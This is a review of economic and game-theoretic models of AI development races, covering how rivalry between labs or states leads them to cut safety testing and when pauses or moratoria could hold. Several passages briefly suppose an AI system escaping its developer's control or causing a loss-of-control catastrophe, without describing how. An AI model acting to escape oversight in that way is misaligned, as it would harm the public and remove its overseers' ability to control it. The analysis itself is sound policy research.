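In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson randomly assigned 115 people to compete or not in a card game that measures risk-taking. Competitors were more physiologically aroused but, on average, took no more risk than non-competitors. However, any losses in such a game fall on the player who takes the gamble, so no one else shares the risk.

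In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs online with 18,123 participants. Competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an effect size of about −0.09. This means a randomly chosen competitor would behave better than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 48 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

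The results varied between designs by more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so one reasonable experiment might find a moderate harm and another a small benefit. The half of the designs that other teams rated highest for quality showed no clear sign of harm. These findings only weakly support the idea that competition corrupts people in general. The experiments also differ from AI development, where the rewards are enormous and decisions are made by organisations whose members may each see only part of the risk.

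Two companies that released equally capable models on the same day would score equally well on every performance measure from the classroom studies, the programming contests and the patent data, even if one had spent three months on safety testing and the other a week.

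## Models of why rival developers cut safety

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of when a developer would cut safety work, for example by shortening three months of testing to a week. They assume that safety work takes time or resources the developer could use to get ahead. They then work out how much safety the developer would give up under given conditions, and what would make it give up less.

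### A leader and a follower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster.

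A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can let the leader win, for an average payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*, or overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, for an average payoff of about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is better if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore can't go above Δ/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake, and it has no reason to go lower, since that would only make a disaster more likely.

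With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. At that level, the chance of disaster is 60 percent. To catch up, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2, the same as from losing. If enmity is only 0.2, the limit rises to 1, so the leader can be completely safe with the same lead. Between companies, "enmity" could simply be the commercial cost of coming second rather than hatred.

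In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the effect of adding teams depends on what the teams know. The model draws each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety, and raising μ always lowers the risk of disaster or leaves it at zero. When every team knows every other team's capability, adding teams makes a disaster more likely, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. With μ and enmity both at 1, the formulas give a 67 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 83 percent for five.

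But if each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 percent when μ is 1, but lowers it from 3 percent to about 1 percent when μ is 5.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind can still finish first. The model also counts only the winner's safety, although a company that comes second may still run a dangerous system. Finally, it leaves out courts, regulators and customers who might go elsewhere, so a careless winner faces no penalty apart from the disaster itself.

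### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing, 33 percent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both know everything. A team that knows it is weak, or almost level with its rival, has more reason to cut corners than a team that can't tell whether doing so would change the result. When enmity is lower, however, teams can be safer knowing both capabilities than knowing only their own.

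The earlier model's result is awkward for anyone who wants AI developers to be more open about their progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that the result depends on how much luck is involved. It keeps most of the earlier model, with two states as the competitors, but lets the weaker performer win some of the time. A parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73 percent when it is 5, and near certainty when it is 50. The earlier model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

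More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. When capabilities are published, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In a high-enmity example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, publishing capabilities is riskier than keeping them private only when the decisiveness parameter *m* is above about 6. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time. In less decisive races, publishing makes both states safer.

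One historical illustration of the model is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The boast spurred the Americans on instead of discouraging them. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a race. It doesn't test the model, because it was chosen as an illustration and because the greatest danger in the missile race was war, while the model is about disasters in developing and using a technology.

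The effect of openness on AI safety therefore depends partly on how decisive the race is, which nobody has a good way to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as developers become more certain about what it takes to succeed. If so, openness may help early in a race but become more dangerous near the end.

A variant of the model assumes that the loser's safety matters too. Each state then bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions but gets only part of their benefit if it wins. When the states know nothing about capabilities, giving their precautions equal weight cuts the safety level by 45 percent if enmity is 0.9 and neither state was completely safe to begin with. This variant probably fits AI companies better than a model in which only the winner can do harm, since the companies all train and run powerful systems.

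### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can choose any level of safety if it accepts the risk of losing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms with limited resources, which each firm divides between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In this model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed and the resulting AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

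Suppose a firm's chance of arriving first equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed. A firm with no rivals is certain to arrive first, so spending more only brings the date forward. If one of two equal firms spends 1 percent more, its chance of arriving first rises by about 0.5 percent relative to its previous level, because its own spending also raises the total. With ten equal firms, the same increase raises a firm's chance by about 0.9 percent. A firm with more rivals therefore gets a larger proportional increase in its chance of arriving first by speeding up, while the loss of safety stays roughly the same.

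Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms cut safety so much that AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner. Firms continue to race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita work, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

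In a hypothetical example, a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rivals, and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent, the winner expects −20 (40 from the good outcome and −60 from the bad one), but a firm that drops out while a rival builds AGI expects −60. Each firm would therefore rather win than watch a rival win, though all would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave them at 0. With these payoffs, the critical market size is the number of firms at which the chance of catastrophe passes 50 percent.

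The danger doesn't deter any firm in this example because it is equally large whoever wins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds a separate model around this point, in which the size of the catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy. It cancels exactly only if a firm's conduct can't change the risk. If a firm could build AGI with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and its rival would have a 60 percent chance, the firm has a further reason to want to win. If going slower makes its own system safer, it also has a reason to slow down.

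According to UChicago Harris, the model helps explain why heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. They may be sincere, because a firm trapped in such a race would benefit from a rule that slowed everyone. But they might also want publicity, or rules that burden smaller rivals, so their behaviour is not strong evidence for the model.

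The critical size also matters for policies that restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In an industry below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer, because firms can do more safety work alongside their work on capabilities, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers or a cautious public project could help under some conditions.

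The results depend heavily on holding the industry's total resources fixed when comparing markets with different numbers of companies. This assumption works well for studying a large company splitting into two, or two companies merging, but less well for a new company that arrives with its own investors and data centres.

### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model the release of a finished system. Two firms each decide whether to release their system in the first of two periods or spend that period testing it. A system may be unsafe. If it is, releasing it harms society, and the firm pays for part of the harm. An early release reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it in the second period if it isn't. Testing gives less certain information but harms nobody. The firm that releases first gets a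 larger share of the later market.

Competition can make both firms release early even when both would earn more by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two firms have almost identical systems, that these have an 80 percent chance of being safe, and that one period of testing would show whether they are. The later market is worth 100 if the systems are safe. Releasing early costs a firm 10 on average, because the expected liability is larger than the early profits.

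If both firms wait, each has a four-in-five chance of earning 50, half of the total of 100, so each expects 40. If one releases early and captures 70 percent of the later market, it expects 46 and the other expects 24. If both release early, each expects 30. Releasing early is better for each firm whatever its rival does, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Firms are more likely to release early when the first-mover advantage is larger and when their systems are more similar. A firm that releases first takes customers from its rival only if the rival also has a safe product to sell, which is more likely when the systems are alike. Choi and colleagues think this is a realistic concern, since most current AI systems derive from a small set of similar models. In some cases, it is an equilibrium for both firms to release early and also for both to wait, so a firm rushes only because it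 expects its rival to rush. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

Firms can also release too late when testing reveals little and release is the only good way to learn whether a system is safe. If the two firms' systems are alike, each can wait for the other to release and learn most of what it needs to know without risking any liability. Both may then hold back even when their joint profits would be higher if both released. In the model, as the probability that a system is unsafe rises, firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late. At still higher probabilities, neither firm would release early even if the two cooperated.

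"Too late" here means too late to maximise the firms' combined profits. When the possible harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues find that the public is usually best off if neither firm releases in the first period, so a firm that waits for its rival may benefit the public. The case for learning by releasing also depends on the developer being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that escapes its developer's control.

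Choi and colleagues' results on liability cast doubt on the view that courts can keep competition safe. For a firm without rivals, liability works if the firm pays for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefits. For example, a firm that earns a quarter of the total benefit should pay for a quarter of the harm. With two firms this is not enough, because each still gains by taking customers from the other. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for regulating risky releases directly.

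### The prize and the shared hazard

Each lab in Gan's model has two reasons to hurry. It could win the commercial prize, and its rivals bear most of the shared hazard. Gan tries to separate the effects of these two incentives.

In one model, three labs pass through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55 percent of the time.

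Delay makes the takeoff safer because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan assumes in the baseline that a year of this research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

If one of three labs arrived a month later, it would lose 0.25 percent of its expected value because later profits are worth less, and about 2.5 percent because its chance of winning the prize would fall. To accept the delay, it would need at least 2.75 percent in extra safety. But the lab receives only a third of the safety benefit, since its two rivals are protected too, so the total benefit would have to be about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, no lab loses ground to a rival and the labs count the whole benefit,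 so a total of 0.25 percent is enough.

In the model, the takeoff lasts 18 months when the labs race, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. The table shows what happens when Gan removes each reason to hurry.

| Situation | Safety benefit needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
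|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race for the prize and ignore the harm to rivals | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Labs race for the prize but count all the harm they cause | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins, but labs ignore the harm to rivals | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, but the share that comes from removing the contest for the prize depends on the order of the changes. If Gan removes the contest first, this accounts for 63 points, or 91 percent of the total reduction. If Gan first makes the labs count all the harm they cause, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

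The order matters because the two reasons to hurry multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Removing either reason would remove most of the danger, so quoting the 91 percent alone would wrongly suggest that rivalry for the prize is nearly the whole problem.

This common rule also nearly halts capability research. A milder rule that delays arrival by at most a year gives a 30-month takeoff and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. Both rules maximise the labs' joint profits and leave out the public's losses in a catastrophe and customers' gains from better AI. The 69-month figure therefore suggests that even labs concerned only with themselves could want to go much slower than they would while racing, but it doesn't estimate the ideal speed for society.

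### Where Gan's fit fails

Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, and Gan chose the size of the prize. Gan also set the value of a head start to match the assumed 50 percent of computing power. The other reasons to hurry could account for only a small part of that speed, so the contest had to account for the rest. This is partly why the contest makes up so much of the result.

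If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when Gan removes it second, an average of 44 percent. Below about 11.8 percent, the model no longer fits, because the danger is so small that labs would spend more than half of their computing power on capability research even if speed had no effect on who won the prize. This is a serious limitation, because the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent in surveys Gan cites. Gan replies that a higher number is appropriate because the model describes a takeoff at full speed, while the usual estimates also cover slower and safer futures.

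The fit also fails in three other cases:

- The takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months.
- A year's pause at the start would still leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49 percent.
- More than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having powerful systems in use, as opposed to the process of making them more powerful.

In these cases, no value of a head start makes the labs settle on using half of their computing power for research, but they can still race. If Gan keeps the baseline value of a head start and shortens the takeoff to a year or less, the labs put all the computing power they can into capability research.

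### Adding labs, or making them more careful

In Gan's model, as in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors mean more danger, even though Gan lets every new lab bring its own computing power. Two labs devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four or five labs devote 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent chance.

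These figures hold the industry's total danger constant at any given speed, so each lab's share shrinks as more labs join. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five. The clearest exception in these models is a race between highly unequal teams that know only their own capability. That doesn't closely resemble an industry whose leading companies are close in capability and sell their models to the public.

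In Gan's model, requiring every lab to do more safety work has a limited effect because labs respond by doing more capability research. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, but labs also raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the chance is 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which provides for safety audits but no limit on speed, to lower the risk without slowing the race. The model may overstate how much labs would increase capability research, because its labs lose nothing by taking computing power away from their customers.

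### Open publication and one lab's restraint

Surprisingly, open publication could slow the labs as much as a common rule would. In Gan's ideal case, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all of them advance together and none can gain a lead. Because each lab's research also moves every other lab forward, the benefit to a lab of arriving sooner comes with the full danger of everyone arriving sooner. Each lab therefore faces the same choice as the industry as a whole.

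In practice, labs could delay publication by a few months, which would restore part of the head start, or keep their best findings to themselves. Gan also notes that foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published. The model covers only the danger that labs lose control, so it leaves out criminals or terrorists who might use published findings. Its result is therefore better evidence about why labs race than about what they should publish.

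If one of the three labs instead slows down alone, to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would require, its rivals reduce their own research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, and this 18-point reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule achieves. Gan emphasises how small that fraction is, but the model's result also contradicts the common claim that one company's restraint is pointless because its rivals will press ahead.

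How rivals respond when one lab shows a little restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab has anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline falls exactly on this threshold. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, if one firm credibly commits to going more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can be better off.

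The commitment has to be credible. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader quietly raises its safety level to 1, the follower doesn't know that it could raise its own and still win. It stays at 0.2 and wins, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

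If the follower can see that the leader has committed to complete safety, the follower can win with a safety level of almost 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20 percent. The leader loses the race but is no worse off, because its expected payoff is about 0.4 either way.

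## Models of when rivals would slow down

In most of the models so far, developers decide once how careful to be and cannot react to one another. Their choices may change if they can watch their rivals and adjust. If a developer slows down, its rivals may slow down too or take the lead, and whether slowing down makes sense can depend on which it expects.

### Capability, safety and hazard

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a speed of 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. Neither firm can change *g*.

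There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face some chance per unit of time of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This hazard depends on the gap between capability and safety and can grow as the gap widens, so a firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow with its own capability, with strength *a*, and shrink with its rival's, with a smaller strength *b*. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.3, and both firms develop at full speed, each firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time. The firms in the model care only about profits, but Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the public's losses.

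### When pacing is worth more than racing

Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate *a* − *b*, but they take on the hazard. If both pace, they move at speed *g* alongside the threshold. Their profits then grow only at *g*(*a* − *b*), but they face no danger. Pacing therefore costs each firm (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) in growth, and it is worth at least as much as racing when

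effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable to the firms as it is under the actual, changing hazard. With *g* at 0.5, *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.3, the bar is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, the chance of disaster is just under 10 percent a year.

For example, suppose the hazard is a constant 0.15 and the firms discount future profits at 0.3 a year. Pacing is then worth five times a firm's current annual profit, and racing four times. Below the bar, both firms would rather race together than pace together, so they aren't in a dilemma. The public may still object strongly, because the firms don't count its losses.

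### Why firms might race even when pacing pays more

That comparison shows what the firms would choose together, but each firm controls only its own speed. If both slow down, each loses some growth from its own capability but also suffers less from its rival's. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)*a*, which is 0.25 in the example, without that offsetting benefit. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard passes 0.25, even though both firms would be better off if both slowed down at any hazard above 0.1.

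| Effective hazard in the example | What both firms would choose together | Which of the two patterns is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing | Racing only |
| Between 0.1 and 0.25 | Pacing | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff equals the threshold for pacing to be worthwhile, because a firm that races alone always earns at least as much as it would if both raced. If pacing together is worth less than both racing, either firm will break away.

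The middle range works like an assurance game. Firms can sustain pacing there through the threat that if either stops pacing, both will race forever. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium, so carrying it out would be in each firm's own interest.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, since the firms give up less speed to stay safe. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1. A constant hazard of 0.15 would then rule out racing. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows with the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances, because firms that move only slightly faster than safety stay close to the threshold for a long time and face little danger there.

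Pacing could become harder to start the longer firms put it off. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, two equally capable firms already above the threshold will wait for safety to catch up only if that would take no more than about a year. If it would take longer, they do better by continuing to race, because waiting means losing growth while the danger continues. With a hazard of 0.24, they would wait for up to about two years.

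If one firm is ahead, the pacing pattern requires it to let the other catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety does. This is a problem for anyone who, like Amodei, wants to slow down and stay well ahead of China. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to firms, but their pattern is only one way of pacing, and others may preserve a lead.

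### Secret progress and the case for openness

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. But AI companies often have more capable systems internally than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly races during the delay can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead once both are racing.

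In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, the longest delay that allows pacing is about 22 months. With a hazard of 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, it is about four months. Above the upper cutoff of 0.25, pacing can survive any delay, because firms no longer need the threat of a race to keep them from racing.

Companies could therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators embedded in their teams. The exact delays depend on the doubtful assumption that a system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its owner deploys it. But an undeployed system might escape during testing, which would make secret racing less attractive, or speed up its owner's research, which would make secret racing more attractive.

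Openness helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms keep responding to one another, so each can check that the other is still holding back. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' earlier finding that teams can be safer when they know less about one another's capabilities, but in that model each team sets its safety level once, so it cannot later reward a rival for being careful. Openness is therefore more likely to help when developers have some arrangement to monitor. If they learn only that the race is close, it is more likely to do harm.

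### Waiting for a rival to stop

A firm may also learn late that its rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this problem in an earlier model that differs in two important ways. A firm that stops can never start again, and the danger comes only from developing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition can push the technology further than a monopolist would, but only up to a limit. That limit is the point where the hazard outweighs the extra profit a firm would get by advancing a little further against a rival that had stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and find it best to stop too.

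When news arrives late, the firm that stops first loses ground for a while and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In the simplest version, where profits depend on *a* and *b* as before and the hazard is constant and larger than *a*, the critical delay is

(hazard − *a* + *b*) / (*a* × discount rate).

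Fudenberg and Koh use a hazard of 1, an *a* of 0.5, a *b* of 0.25 and a discount rate of 0.1, which gives a critical delay of 15 units of time. If the unit is a year, a hazard of 1 means a 63 percent chance of disaster every year. That gives firms an unusually strong reason to stop, which makes the standard seem easy to meet. With a hazard of 0.6, the critical delay falls to seven years, and if the discount rate is also raised to 0.3, it falls to a little over two.

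With faster news, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium in this version, but each firm would still rather stop second, so both may go past the limit while each waits for the other to stop. As news gets faster, a firm gains less by waiting, and the overshoot shrinks towards zero.

Faster monitoring can do harm if firms doubt that their rival would ever stop. Suppose, with the original numbers, that each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which willing firms stop at the same time, though racing forever is also an equilibrium. If news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.

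This happens because quicker news reduces what a firm loses by racing until its rival has proved that it stopped. If both firms do this, neither stops. Once news takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow soon enough. Partial improvements in monitoring could therefore break up an agreement based on trust before they are good enough to replace it.

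The assumption that danger ends when development ends also matters. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard instead stays at its current level after firms stop, a high but steady hazard gives them no reason to stop, because they face it either way. They stop only if going further would raise the hazard enough. Firms that already face a severe hazard have less future profit to protect, so they may race for longer.

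### Racing at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It models two states deciding whether to deploy AGI. Like the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each state may go ahead even if it expects to end up worse off by doing so.

Suppose deploying AGI costs 8, a system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a safe one is worth 20 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe in which each state loses 100. The first state to deploy expects to gain 16 from the prize, lose 20 from catastrophe and spend 8 on deployment, for a total of −12. If it lets its rival deploy first, it expects −20.

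The paper calls the range of prizes for which a state would rather go first at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 10 to 35. Below 10, the prize is too small to justify beating the rival, and above 35, deployment has a positive expected value for the state that goes first. If the loss from a catastrophe is 200 instead of 100, the lower limit stays at 10 but the upper one rises to 60. In this model, a worse catastrophe doesn't deter either state, and it widens the range in which they race at an expected loss.

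However, this result depends on each state assuming the other will deploy. If neither deploys, both get 0, which is much better than −12. A state that expected its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too, so the payoffs in this example describe an assurance game. The paper defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so a state should treat its rival's acceleration as given. That might be true, but much of the disagreement is about whether rivals would respond to restraint.

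States have an even stronger reason to go first if each thinks it is the safer developer. The paper calls this extra reason a "saviour premium", equal to the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the chances of a safe outcome that a state assigns to itself and to its rival. Suppose a state gives itself an 80 percent chance of building a safe system and its rival 70 percent. If the harm from a catastrophe is 100, the premium is 10, and the advantage of going first rises from 8 to 18. The premium alone exceeds the cost of deploying, so the state would want to go first even if the prize were worth nothing.

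If a state believes it is safer than its rival, the prospect of a more severe catastrophe makes it keener to deploy, because it has more to prevent. If it is right, going first reduces the danger compared with losing to its rival. But both states can hold this belief, and at least one of them must be wrong. According to the paper, Amodei, Musk and Altman have used the same reasoning to justify their companies' part in the race. The paper also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, and could speed it up if developers concluded that their rivals were the dangerous ones.

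The paper proposes changing the payoffs through liability and prize-sharing. Developers would put up money before deployment and lose it if they deployed without independent safety certification. Alternatively, a treaty could guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a share of about 42 percent would make each state wait until the prize reached 60, the point at which the two together could expect to gain. Verification would reassure states while both were far from AGI, but late in the race it could lead the state that was behind to panic and deploy an unsafe system before its rival finished.

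These remedies require someone to enforce them. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, suggests a voluntary alternative: an intermediary would help developers share computing power and data, and charge them a fee to fund safety research. This would be a risky way to slow a race, because the sharing itself would speed up development, and the mechanism would close the suicide region only if the safety research didn't also advance capabilities too much.

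### When a moratorium would suit both states

Roussel and colleagues ask when it would be in each of two states' own interest to pause development of superintelligence. In their model, a state that races develops it faster but accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses faces no such risk if it wins, but it is less likely to win against a rival that races.

Four quantities determine the result:

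- The capability gap between the leader and the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control of a superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1.
- Uncertainty about the technology, which makes the contest less predictable.

The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty (0.1). In the right-hand column, the leader is 0.2 ahead and would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. The names of the four possible situations come from Roussel and colleagues.

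| Cost of losing control | Evenly matched states | One state ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race (Preemption) | Both race (Preemption) |
| 2 | Both race or both pause (Trust) | Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) |
| 5 | Both race or both pause (Trust) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
| 10 | Both pause (Safe Harmony) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |

For evenly matched states, a mutual pause becomes possible when the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.6, and it becomes the only stable outcome above about 8.9. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Raising the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that gives up safety for speed is then less confident of winning the race.

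A threshold of 1.6 is not very demanding if losing control could mean human extinction. But two states that "pause" in this model still develop superintelligence, one of them still wins, and nobody faces any danger. A real moratorium might delay the benefits for decades or still leave some risk, and either would make it less attractive. In the model, each state also chooses only once, so it can't pause first and then switch to racing when it sees its rival race.

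Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because concern about losing control of AI has been rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is evidence that more people are worried, but the model depends on how bad political leaders think losing control would be compared with how much they want to win, and a government could found a safety institute and still care more about winning.

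### Laggards who gamble

A large lead may not always be safe, because a laggard might race while the leader pauses. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this problem with two states that learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that learns enough can deploy the technology without risk.

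If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, the laggard waits. If it then catches up, the danger rises because both states begin to deploy. If the states are very hostile and the laggard has a fair chance of success with what it already has, it risks deploying it. In that case, catching up makes the race safer, because the former laggard can compete with a version it understands better. A leader might also deploy sooner to win before a reckless rival causes a disaster.

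Whether a growing American lead over China makes AI safer would therefore depend on how much China fears losing and how close it already is to a usable system. Helping the laggard could likewise reduce or increase the danger. Stafford and colleagues don't recommend managing the gap as a general policy. They suggest that reducing hostility may work better. In their model, more hostility never makes the race safer.

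They also find that making a technology somewhat safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example with fairly low hostility, neither state deploys its most powerful version if each deployment has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If safety research lowers that chance to just under 17 percent, both states always deploy their most powerful versions, and the overall danger rises. Further safety improvements then reduce the danger.

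In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety progress encourages restraint because it lets firms go faster without taking a risk. Those firms avoid the danger only by staying at or below the safety threshold, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' example, the improvement makes the reckless choice itself less dangerous.

A laggard may also hold back if it gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Under some conditions, both states keep to the pact without outside enforcement. For AI, the leader would need discoveries that are valuable to its rival but don't help the rival race.

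### Which assumptions anyone can measure

The size of the hazard is the most important assumption and the hardest to measure. Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6 percent over five years, equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.04 a year. Gan's baseline of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in an 18-month race is equivalent to about 0.9 a year. In the example with cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.25, racing would be the only equilibrium at the panel's figure, and pacing would be the only one at Gan's.

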